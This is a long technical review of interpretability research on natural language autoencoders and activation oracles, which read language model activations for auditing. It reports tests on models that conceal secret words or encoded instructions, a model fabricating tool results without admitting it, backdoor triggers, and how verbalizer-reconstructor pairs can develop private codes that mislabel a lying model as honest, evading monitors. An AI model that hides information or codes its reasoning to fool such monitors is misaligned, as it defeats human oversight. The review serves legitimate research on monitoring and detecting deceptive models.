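Descriptions are more useful to an auditor if they reveal something the model would not say when asked. Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that should help a model predict the next word but that a chat assistant has probably not learned to talk about. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the period of a piece of prose written between 1700 and 1920, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They used between 849 and 996 texts for each and removed any that stated or directly implied the answer.

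They then asked Qwen3-8B, the target model, for each fact in 32 different wordings, giving it either the text itself or only descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the text. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the full text, which answers part of the objection to the tests on Claude.

However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so a stronger model would not need the descriptions, and the knowledge is hidden only relative to a weak one. The verbalizer's warm start also used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to mention things like a text's period. The result could therefore partly reflect what the verbalizer learned from Sonnet, as well as what Qwen's activations contain. Bazzani and Mossing did not compare the verbalizer with a copy of Qwen trained to write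 the same summaries from the text, which would have been a fairer baseline.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal why Qwen made a mistake. Qwen receives 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. The square misled Qwen if it chooses the marked option but answers correctly when the square is absent, and made no difference if it gives the same wrong answer either way. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 then read a description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled descriptions from other cases, and estimated the probability that the square had misled Qwen. This test is more demanding than the one with squares by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which concerns a pattern in the text, because the description has to indicate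 what Qwen would have done without the square.

In a third kind of test, Qwen has to look up a fact, find a citation or check a status, but the tool it needs is broken. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up the missing information without admitting it. They counted how many descriptions of the made-up passage suggested that it was false, for example by calling it "mock license records". About 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts met the same criterion. A phrase like this suggests that the activation marks the information as invented. It is less clear that the model knows it is deceiving anyone, since "mock" could also describe the genre of a text that looks like test data.

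They also borrowed a game called taboo, in which each of 20 models has learned to give hints about its own secret word without saying it. A description passes if a judge who reads it can name the word in three guesses. The word never appears in the conversation, so copying or summarizing the conversation would not be enough.

### Which changes helped

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce noticeably different autoencoders, so Bazzani and Mossing trained three copies of each version. The copies differed so much on the fabrication test that the researchers refused to use it to compare versions. On the other tests, the error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between copies. With only three copies, small differences between versions could easily be due to chance.

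They tried four changes to the standard recipe, and compared each with the version it built on.

| Change | Compared with | Main gains | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from 28 layers instead of one | Standard version | Concepts injected at layer 12; six of the secret words | As good or better elsewhere |
| Input from earlier positions | 28-layer version | Historical period | About equal elsewhere |
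| Reward for true claims in the last 50 iterations | Version with earlier positions | Accuracy of claims about the text | Fewer injected concepts detected |
| Training on averaged activations | 28-layer version | Secret words and injected concepts in wide windows | Similar for single positions, but better on secret words |

The researchers injected each of 58 concepts at layer 12 by adding a vector for it to the activations while the model read an unrelated text, then checked whether the descriptions mentioned the concept. A verbalizer that receives layer 12 directly has an obvious advantage over one that receives only layer 24, and Bazzani and Mossing say this gain is unsurprising. The gain on secret words is more informative. For the words snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag, even the standard verbalizer found the secret more reliably in an early layer than in layer 24, on which it was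 trained. A description of one layer can therefore omit something that the same verbalizer would mention when describing another.

Averaging over neighbouring positions made the secret word harder to detect but fabrications easier to detect. Descriptions revealed the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, so including more positions weakened the signal. A fabrication was about equally visible throughout the made-up passage, so a wider window helped until it extended beyond the passage.

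Combining the first three changes beat the standard version on most tests, but not on the hint test or bloggers' ages. Those two scores also stopped improving early in training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little more to report. They note that even Opus 4.8, working from the text, did much worse on bloggers' ages than on the other two attributes. For hints, they cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, which found that several ways of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

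Longer training did not always help either. Averaged over 12 runs, every score rose steeply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the scores for secret words and injected concepts kept rising for most of the 500 iterations, but the scores for historical period and mathematics fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Descriptions have a fixed maximum length, so phrases that are more useful for reconstruction can displace details an auditor needs.

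This seems to conflict with the steady improvement on the Claude models, but the tests differ. At least some of the Claude tests cover plain facts about the input, which a reconstructor can use. Nobody has shown that the more hidden kinds of information improve along with FVE at that scale. The checkpoint with the best reconstruction may be worse at conveying a particular kind of information, so it makes sense to choose a checkpoint by testing it on the kind needed.

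### Reasoning within a single forward pass

A language model that answers a mathematics problem without writing any steps must do all its reasoning inside the network. If descriptions could show that reasoning, developers could monitor it. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on 4,913 problems by asking a judge whether at least one of five descriptions mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. This standard is generous because one can often guess a plausible technique from the problem alone.

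A stricter test used about 900 competition problems for school pupils to evaluate the publicly released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The models saw ten worked examples of the format and read each problem five times, then had to answer immediately. Graders read the description of the last activation before the model answered, looking for the answer, the method, intermediate values and a coherent line of reasoning. The Qwen descriptions were nearly useless. The table gives the results for the other two models on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model solved 45.

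| Content of the description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best examples, Gemma was asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5) and correctly answered 2. The description contains the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, along with some irrelevant numbers. Descriptions are usually much noisier, with a string of possible answers that may include the right one.

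The gap between right and wrong answers is hard to interpret. The model may reason coherently only when it succeeds. But the verbalizer could also recover the problem, guess the answer and make up steps connecting them, which is easier when the answer is correct. The experimenters tried to rule this out by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statement alone. A single imitation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten did about as well, so good reconstruction doesn't prove that the real descriptions contain anything beyond the problem statement.

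The reconstructions were also too coarse to capture small differences. In one problem, a can of soup costs 24 cents and the model must calculate how many cans a dollar will buy. The experimenters varied the price and recorded the activation each time. For all three models, always guessing the average of these activations gave a smaller error than the autoencoder, so the FVE on this narrow set was below zero, at least when the average was scaled to length 1. Gemma's descriptions still carried some information about the price, but Qwen's apparently carried none.

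Only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers had a description that gave reasonable grounds for a particular explanation of the error. In one, the problem asked for the least $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a kind of composite number, and the smallest of them is 561. When the experimenters removed the mention of Carmichael numbers and steered Gemma with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, Gemma gave the correct answer.

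Two comparisons weaken this as evidence that the description had found the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without seeing the description. When the experimenters tried such corrections on 65 problems, the vector made for each problem fixed 11, and a vector made for a different problem fixed 10. Almost any vector of this kind seems to have a fair chance of moving Gemma off a wrong answer. A successful correction is therefore weak evidence about the cause unless the vector for that problem works clearly better than vectors for other problems.

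The descriptions may also have been taken from too early in the computation. They were based on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, where a linear probe could not predict the first token of Gemma's answer better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. At the last layer, a probe was right about 80% of the time. The probes had little training data, but these results tentatively suggest that Gemma often had not yet computed its answer at the layer the autoencoder reads. For Chalnev's small multiplications, however, the probe found the digit and the descriptions missed it. A bad score alone does not show whether the descriptions missed the answer or the layer did not yet contain it.

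### Readers trained on labelled answers

The main alternative is to train a model directly on questions about activations. In LatentQA, a method by Pan and colleagues, each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, explains how to get these answers without knowing how to read activations. A prompt gives the target model a known attribute, such as a pirate's personality. The activation comes from a conversation with the prompted model, and the question might be how the assistant speaks. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

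Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added more kinds of training data to improve generalization. Besides Pan's data, they used seven classification tasks phrased as yes-or-no questions. They also trained the oracle to predict between one and twenty tokens before or after the position of the activation, which requires no labels and works on any text. The full set had about a million examples. The oracle receives an activation $v$ at its first layer, where the program adds it to the running vector $h$ of a placeholder token after scaling it to the same length:

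$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

Training the oracle for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 90 hours on H200 graphics cards. That is far less than round-trip training took for the smaller Gemma-3-27B, partly because the oracle uses LoRA.

The most convincing tests use target models that learned a secret in fine-tuning, where the secret appears in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training data. On the taboo game with Gemma-2-9B, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that uses the model's internals. In another test, a Llama model followed an encoded instruction that it had learned to conceal. The oracle found the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal technique, but prompting the model in the right way worked better than either. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each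 test and used whichever did better on a separate set of prompts.

They also fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. The oracle saw only activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and had to name a fact such as her favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but recovering the input text would give the oracle only a name, not the other facts about the person. The target models may be partly responsible for the low scores. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the biographies correctly but did barely better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the facts may not be firmly present in the activations.

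More varied training data helped. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle trained on all the data did best. To separate variety from quantity, Karvonen and colleagues kept the number of examples at 400,000 and devoted 60% of them to predicting nearby tokens. The oracle trained on this mix had far fewer question-and-answer examples to learn from but still did better on most tests.

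Results are much worse on questions about what the target model is about to do. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on LessWrong, reports that an oracle could hardly predict whether a model would answer A or B from the tokens just before the model's reply, scoring 0.55 where guessing gives 0.5. On arithmetic problems, it output made-up numbers regardless of the problem. It was better at recovering nearby text. For the preceding tokens, it scored 0.45 on a measure of overlap, compared with 0.20 for a language model that saw the same tokens as text. So the oracle gets information from activations, but much of it seems to be about the surrounding text.

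An oracle may also answer from its own reasoning. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics could draw that conclusion from the clues and report it as the model's. This happened with the competition problems, where an oracle for Qwen3-8B that received activations from a problem's text produced convincing solutions just as often when Qwen itself got the answer badly wrong. A linear probe can answer only one question, but it is easier to trust than an oracle because it is too simple to do much reasoning of this kind.

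Round-trip training might prepare a verbalizer well for answering questions, if it teaches the verbalizer to read activations in general. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers for Opus 4.6 from four points in training and fine-tuned each on Pan's questions. For comparison, they trained other copies of Opus on PastLens, a simpler exercise in which the model receives an activation and must reproduce up to 50 of the tokens before it. They then fine-tuned these copies on the same questions.

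Every verbalizer did better than a copy of Opus with no preparation. But PastLens often did about as well with less compute, and a verbalizer with only the warm start sometimes beat one with round-trip training. Most of the benefit may therefore come from adapting to activations as input rather than from the round trip. This conclusion is less certain because rewording a question could change a score by 10%, which is a lot if the methods are close, and because after two or three million PastLens examples, models sometimes ignored the question about hints and kept reproducing the preceding text.

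### Information that may resist words

A description might be unable to express some of the information in an activation, however well the verbalizer is trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a secret trigger appears in its input. The model may be unable to state its trigger, even though techniques that analyse its internal mechanisms can detect it. They don't know whether descriptions of the model's activations would reveal the trigger. They say the problem does not appear to have hindered their audits, but this is only mildly reassuring, because auditors who missed a trigger would probably not know they had missed it.

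Most of the failures in the tests above have simpler explanations than that the information can't be put into words. Digits and language names are easy to write down. Chalnev's descriptions became much better at identifying languages once the training text included more of them, and Bazzani and Mossing found secret words by reading other layers. Showing that information can't be put into words would require a probe that finds it reliably, which few of the tests include, and several verbalizers, trained in different ways, that all fail to convey it.

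Fine differences of degree are a more likely example of what descriptions miss. A sentence can easily state that a model leans towards the answer 15, but it is a clumsy way to record exactly how far, or how this case differs from a thousand similar ones. A long enough description could give the numbers, but nobody would learn anything from reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that descriptions currently give no insight into how a model arranges its representations in space, how it combines them across layers or what algorithm it runs. A single activation may not contain this information.

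A verbalizer is a whole language model, so it could also in principle read information stored in ways too complicated for simpler tools. A linear probe can detect only information that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers would reveal, and a sparse autoencoder has a similar restriction. To demonstrate this advantage, researchers would need to find a fact that the verbalizer reports and linear probes cannot detect, and have some assurance that the verbalizer did not infer the fact for itself.

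## Why good reconstruction can come with false descriptions

A description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld give the example of a description with two parts. The first places the activation at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the apologetic words alone, deleting the second part would not change the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might change the score very little.

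In Šekrst and Geld's terms, the first part identifies the activation and the second characterizes it. They argue that testing a characterization requires changing the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Anthropic researchers did this with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude Haiku 3.5 seemed to work out "Texas" before answering "Austin". When they replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. A reconstruction score doesn't depend on any such prediction.

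### How much truth the score rewards

The objection holds for claims that don't affect the reconstruction, but some claims about motives do affect it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 3 for a text about medicine and −3 for a text about law. The second is 1 if the model is about to answer honestly and −1 if it is about to lie. If all four combinations are equally common, the average activation is zero and the variance is $3^2+1^2=10$. Suppose also that every description gets the topic right. The table gives the FVE for four ways of treating the motive, both with a reconstructor trained on these descriptions and with one that uses the words' ordinary meanings.

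| Claim about the motive | Reconstructor trained with the verbalizer | Literal reconstructor |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Missing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Random | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Always false | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A reconstructor trained with the verbalizer learns to ignore random claims and to interpret consistently false ones as their opposites. The literal reconstructor is off by 2 on the second number whenever the claim is false, which adds a squared error of 4 and lowers the FVE by 0.4.

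Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could therefore reply that training rewards information about motives if the activation contains it. Here that information is worth a tenth of the score. But "honest" and "lying" could swap meanings without lowering the score, just as "left" and "right" could in unpaired translation. Only the pretrained starting weights, the warm start and the penalty for drifting keep words to their ordinary meanings. This protection is probably weaker for motives than for topics, because Claude could only guess at motives when writing its summaries.

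A second reply is that edits to a description can change the target model's behaviour in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt showed that even numbers earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of an activation from the system prompt, and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. It gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random steering vector. The edit did not add a request for odd numbers, so this is better evidence than the rabbit and mouse example, where the edited text contained the new rhyme word.

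Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice. They object that it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output, and that steering would affect each of these in the same way. For many purposes, an auditor would not need to know which. But the experiment supports only the claims the researchers edited and tested, and a typical description contains many other claims.

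Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat good reconstruction as proof that a description is true either. They recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses and checking these by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works less well where people need it most. Researchers can check an explanation of ordinary behaviour by steering the model or searching its training data, but there may be no independent record for checking a description of a hidden motive.

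### The right activation with the wrong account

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the objection on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The activations came from near the end of 40 chatbot conversations. For each activation $h$, the verbalizer's description competed with up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor scored each text $c$ by

$$\cos(AR(c), h).$$

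The right description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. In a second test, another language model changed one claim in the description to contradict the original, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of comparisons with these altered versions. The 95% interval, based on 35 conversations, is 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. When Denamganaï used the descriptions to pick out the right activation from all 40, the altered ones succeeded 94.9% of the time and the originals 95.0%.

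The geometry explains why one false claim costs so little. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new error is roughly

$$\sqrt{22^2+1.6^2}\approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}.$$

A false claim increased the measured reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees on average, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to new wording than to a new falsehood.

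A serious weakness of Denamganaï's comparison is that it has to assume the verbalizer's original description is true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the input text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims made by the released autoencoder for this model. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would make a result near 50% unsurprising. The test shows that the reconstructor is barely sensitive to small changes in content, but it is weaker evidence that the reconstructor cannot distinguish true details from false ones.

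### Invented details

To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims about the input text from descriptions by the Opus 4.6 autoencoder and check each against the text. Claims about themes held up more often than claims about specific details. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, the judge marked a mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as false because the text was about Korean historical records but did not include that source. (This is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, so the error was a near miss.)

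The researchers also described the last ten tokens of each text. A claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. Repetition is useful evidence, but the ten descriptions are not independent, because the same verbalizer writes them all from similar activations. If the verbalizer tends to draw a certain false conclusion from a topic, it will probably repeat that conclusion across the descriptions.

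In a third analysis, Šekrst and Geld deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a related falsehood did more than deleting an unrelated one. The results were too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Šekrst and Geld conclude that claims help reconstruction by being close to the right region of activation space, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. This fits the data, but truth is still relevant because a false description can be partly true. For example, a description that names the wrong Joseon king still conveys the right dynasty.

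Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though training should gradually remove false claims if true ones help reconstruction more. They measured this only for claims about the input text, so the rate for claims about the model's thinking is unknown.

Lek and colleagues found a slightly worse trend when they trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful, but the share of unsupported or contradicted claims also rose. The researchers measured usefulness by having a language model answer questions from the descriptions alone, and had the same model separately check every claim against the input text. For the text "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", one description correctly said that the passage was giving someone's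 real name, but offered the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

The share of such claims was 76% to 93% in the four released autoencoders that Lek and colleagues tested. Using the same descriptions, the judge picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Both results are possible because a description can convey the topic, the style and what must come next while getting every name wrong.

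These figures overstate the number of falsehoods, since a claim also counts as unsupported if it is about something the text doesn't contain, such as a correct mention of a planned rhyme. By late in training, the share of unsupported claims had risen by no more than 11 percentage points, so most of them were already there after the warm start. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. Two quantities that both rise during training will usually correlate, so these correlations do not establish that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

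Zhang and Turner provide more direct evidence in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. As Denamganaï reports, they trained one autoencoder from ordinary summaries and another from implausible claims. The two reached similar FVEs, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second one's. Before the round-trip training, 21% of the ordinary autoencoder's claims had been judged plausible. The judge seems to have been strict, since few claims passed in any condition, but that would not explain the gap between the two autoencoders.

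Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, asked whether reconstruction depends on individual claims at all. The test covered 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, and replaced each in turn with a false alternative. Let $\tilde r(z)$ be the similarity between an activation and its reconstruction from the description $z$, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with claim $c$ falsified, the contribution of the claim is

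$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

The full descriptions scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims contributed more than 0.05. Dingeto treats 2.1% as a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a related control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Linear probes recovered specific facts from these activations about a third as well as the general gist, which suggests that the figure is low partly because much of the detail was missing from the activations. A verbalizer that has learned to write several detailed snippets will then invent some of the details.

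### Descriptions that only recover the text

A description can be true and still reveal nothing about the model beyond what it has read. Text inversion, in which the description repeats the input, can produce a good reconstruction because an activation depends heavily on its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, though this does not dominate. They point out that descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, too few to copy many of the training texts in full. But a description would not need to copy much, since the last few tokens of the input alone were enough for a fairly good reconstruction in Bazzani and Mossing's test.

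According to Denamganaï, Anurin found that released autoencoders mostly summarize their input and invent many quotations. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, but reconstruction worsened by an amount equivalent to losing 20% to 60% of the improvement from round-trip training. The information that transfers is probably mostly about the text. The rest could be information about the particular model, or only a difference in writing habits. Labelled readers show a similar pattern. The oracle in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* was much better at recovering nearby tokens than at predicting what the model would do.

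An auditor usually has the transcript already, so a tool that reads activations helps only if it settles something the transcript leaves open. Denamganaï makes this precise. Let $\pi$ be one run of the model, including its weights, input and computation, and let $A(\pi)$ be all the claims that are true of that run. If a tool reads $X(\pi)$ and finds the value $x$, it settles only the claims that are true of every run with that value:

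$$A_X(x)=\bigcap\{A(\pi') : X(\pi')=x\}.$$

A reader can check whether the word "trademark" appears in a conversation by reading the conversation. But the transcript may not reveal a secret word that the model learned in fine-tuning and never writes, because two models with different secrets could produce the same transcript. Reading the activations could therefore reveal more than reading the transcript, if the activations contain the secret.

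Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues studied whether activation readers convey privileged information, meaning information from the target's internals that someone with only the input could not get. According to Denamganaï, they found that a reader could solve existing benchmarks from the transcript alone. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a reader uses the activation for anything beyond recovering the text. Denamganaï proposes a stricter test in which experimenters steer a model into two different internal states but keep the transcript the same. Someone who read only the transcript would have to guess which state the model was in, so any reader that did better than chance would have to be using the activations.

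### Conclusions that the verbalizer draws itself

Li and colleagues also found that activation readers often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's. Suppose an activation shows only that a text is about the final of the 1998 football World Cup. A verbalizer could add that France won, whether or not the target model had retrieved that fact. Because France did win, checking the description against the text or an encyclopedia would not expose the error if the activation lacked that information.

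A natural language autoencoder makes such errors hard to detect because its verbalizer starts from the target's weights. The verbalizer therefore tends to encode the same facts as the target and make the same inferences, including some that the target could have made but did not.

Yet the shared weights may also make the verbalizer better at reading the target. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), language models learned to predict how changing part of a target model's internal state would affect its output. For example, the explainer model must predict whether the target's completion of "Paris is the capital of" will change when part of its state is replaced with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". Qwen3-8B was the best explainer of Qwen3-8B, which supports using a copy of the target as the verbalizer. But the explainers were trained on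 examples with known outcomes, which a verbalizer lacks for most of what it writes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbalizer can infer things the activation does not contain. They suggest it has less opportunity to do so than a model answering a follow-up question about a whole transcript, because it receives only one activation and no question that might suggest an answer. When they asked one of their activation oracles why a model had answered a query about electronic locks as it did, the oracle made up an explanation about users choosing a memorable brand name. These are reasonable arguments for trusting an unprompted description more than a prompted one, but the problem remains because one activation can summarize a long context and a language model can infer a great deal from a summary.

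### Private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop conventions that a human reader does not know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such steganography by shuffling the bullet points in descriptions, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. Each change reduced FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow over training. If the descriptions had relied on a code that depended on exact English words or the order of the points, FVE would probably have fallen more.

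Removing contradictions from the description or condensing it to two or three sentences also lowered FVE substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't take this as clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove information. But the drop from removing contradictions suggests that contradictory claims can help the reconstructor. For instance, if a description gives two incompatible names, the reconstructor might produce an activation between those it would produce from each name alone. A human reader who took either name literally would be misled.

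Denamganaï found a similar result with paraphrases written by a model that had not trained with the pair. The typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation, while shuffling the individual words moved it by 15.2%. About one paraphrase in twenty moved it by more than 25%, although a judge had found no change in meaning, so a few descriptions may depend on particular wording. The paraphrasing model and the autoencoder both came from Qwen2.5-7B, so the test could miss conventions that both inherited from it.

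A code can also consist of false statements in plain English, and paraphrase tests would not detect it. In the earlier example, whenever the model is about to lie, the verbalizer writes that the model is honest. If someone paraphrased that statement or translated it into French, the reconstructor would still decode it to mean that the model is about to lie.

Dingeto found such codes in artificial data. The texts were short stories and marketplace scenes made by filling slots in a template, so every fact in them was known. In all five standard training runs, the pair developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. It was as if the verbalizer wrote "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp. In one case, the coded claim was about a slot that the target model had not yet read, so it could not have described anything in the activation.

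It is uncertain how much this applies to large autoencoders. A template gives the verbalizer a small set of words and the same few slots in every description, which makes a fixed convention easy to learn. But Dingeto saw a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words that its verbalizer reported as being in the input, but only 6% of those words actually appeared in it. For the released Qwen autoencoder, Dingeto attributes the ungrounded details mainly to information missing from the activation and does not claim that the pair uses a code.

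### Changing the reconstructor or the reward

One remedy is to score descriptions with a reconstructor that has never seen the verbalizer's output. In the earlier example, this would lower the FVE of the always-false description from 1.0 to 0.6. When Dingeto tried this on the artificial data, the independent reconstructor depended on 8% to 23% of the coded claims, compared with 53% to 89% for the original. It still depended on true claims, so it was not simply a worse reconstructor.

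Training data for an independent reconstructor is hard to find. Dingeto could generate true descriptions from the template, but nobody has true descriptions of real activations. The reconstructor could train on model-written summaries instead, but it might then give a low score to anything the summaries left out, including a real discovery. It would also share many conventions with the verbalizer if both started from the same model.

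Šekrst and Geld propose separating the parts of a description that identify from those that characterize, and testing the characterizing claims by intervention. An auditor would change one such claim and compare the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. If they were the same, the reconstruction score would be no evidence for the claim, and the auditor would mark it as unverified. If they differed, the auditor could steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changed as the claim implies. This test loses much of the speed that makes descriptions attractive, and it works only for claims that imply a definite prediction. It also needs controls, such as steering with unrelated vectors, because these corrected Gemma's mathematics answers almost as often as the intended vectors did.

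Lek and colleagues change what the reconstructor has to predict. For activations and reconstructions of length 1, the lowest possible average error for a description $z$ is

$$2-2\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that receive this description. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. A description that rules out up and down leaves two opposite directions, which average to zero. The best possible error is still 2, the same as with no description, even though half the possibilities are gone.

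Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps. The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its description helps across different amounts of noise. In Lek and colleagues' tests, replacing the usual method with Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful overall.

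That is a real improvement, but most claims still lacked support from the text. The new reward measures information more fully but doesn't require it to be true, so false descriptions that form a consistent code would still earn a high reward. Flow-NLA also replaces the simple reconstructor, which turns a description into a single vector, with one that represents a range of possible activations. Editing a description and steering with the difference would therefore take more work.

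### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's preferred remedy changes the target model instead of the autoencoder. During training, small linear classifiers read the target's activations and predict chosen facts about the text, such as whether a certain word occurred recently. With $\theta$ for the target's weights, $\phi$ for those of the classifiers and $y$ for the correct labels, training minimizes

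$$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal L_\phi(h(\theta),y).$$

The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss. The second, weighted by $w$, trains the target to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can decode. Dingeto calls the method RECAP and tests it with new probes so that the result does not depend on the classifiers used in training.

On the artificial data, new verbalizers reported the chosen facts almost perfectly and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M with 64 chosen words, new probes detected whether a word was present with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. (AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The increase in language-modelling loss was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words but noticeable with 512. About 44% to 46% of the words a new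 verbalizer reported were correct, up from 6%. So even when the information was easy to read, the verbalizer conveyed only part of it and was less reliable than the probe.

The probe can also detect false descriptions that score well. Dingeto replaced a true word in a description with one absent from the text, choosing the replacement that gave the best reconstruction score. Choosing words this way removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word. The probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51.

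RECAP gives up the main advantage of unsupervised descriptions, because someone must choose in advance which facts to make readable and supply their labels. Nobody can supply reliable labels for a probe for "intends to deceive". RECAP did not help with words outside the chosen set. It also requires access to the target's training, and its effect wears off within a few hundred steps of later fine-tuning unless the classifiers remain in use. A readable fact also need not affect what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activations that contained the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

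### Replacing descriptions with example texts

One can avoid judging a description's truth by not writing one. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a language model to write example texts that produce a given activation or direction in the target model. They call it a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM). For a direction $v$ and an example text $x$, the score is

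$$s(v,x)=\max_t \cos(v,h_t(x)),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the target's activation at token $t$ of the example. Anyone can check the score by running the example through the target model. Since the target stays fixed and no reconstructor is involved, there is no partner with which to develop a code.

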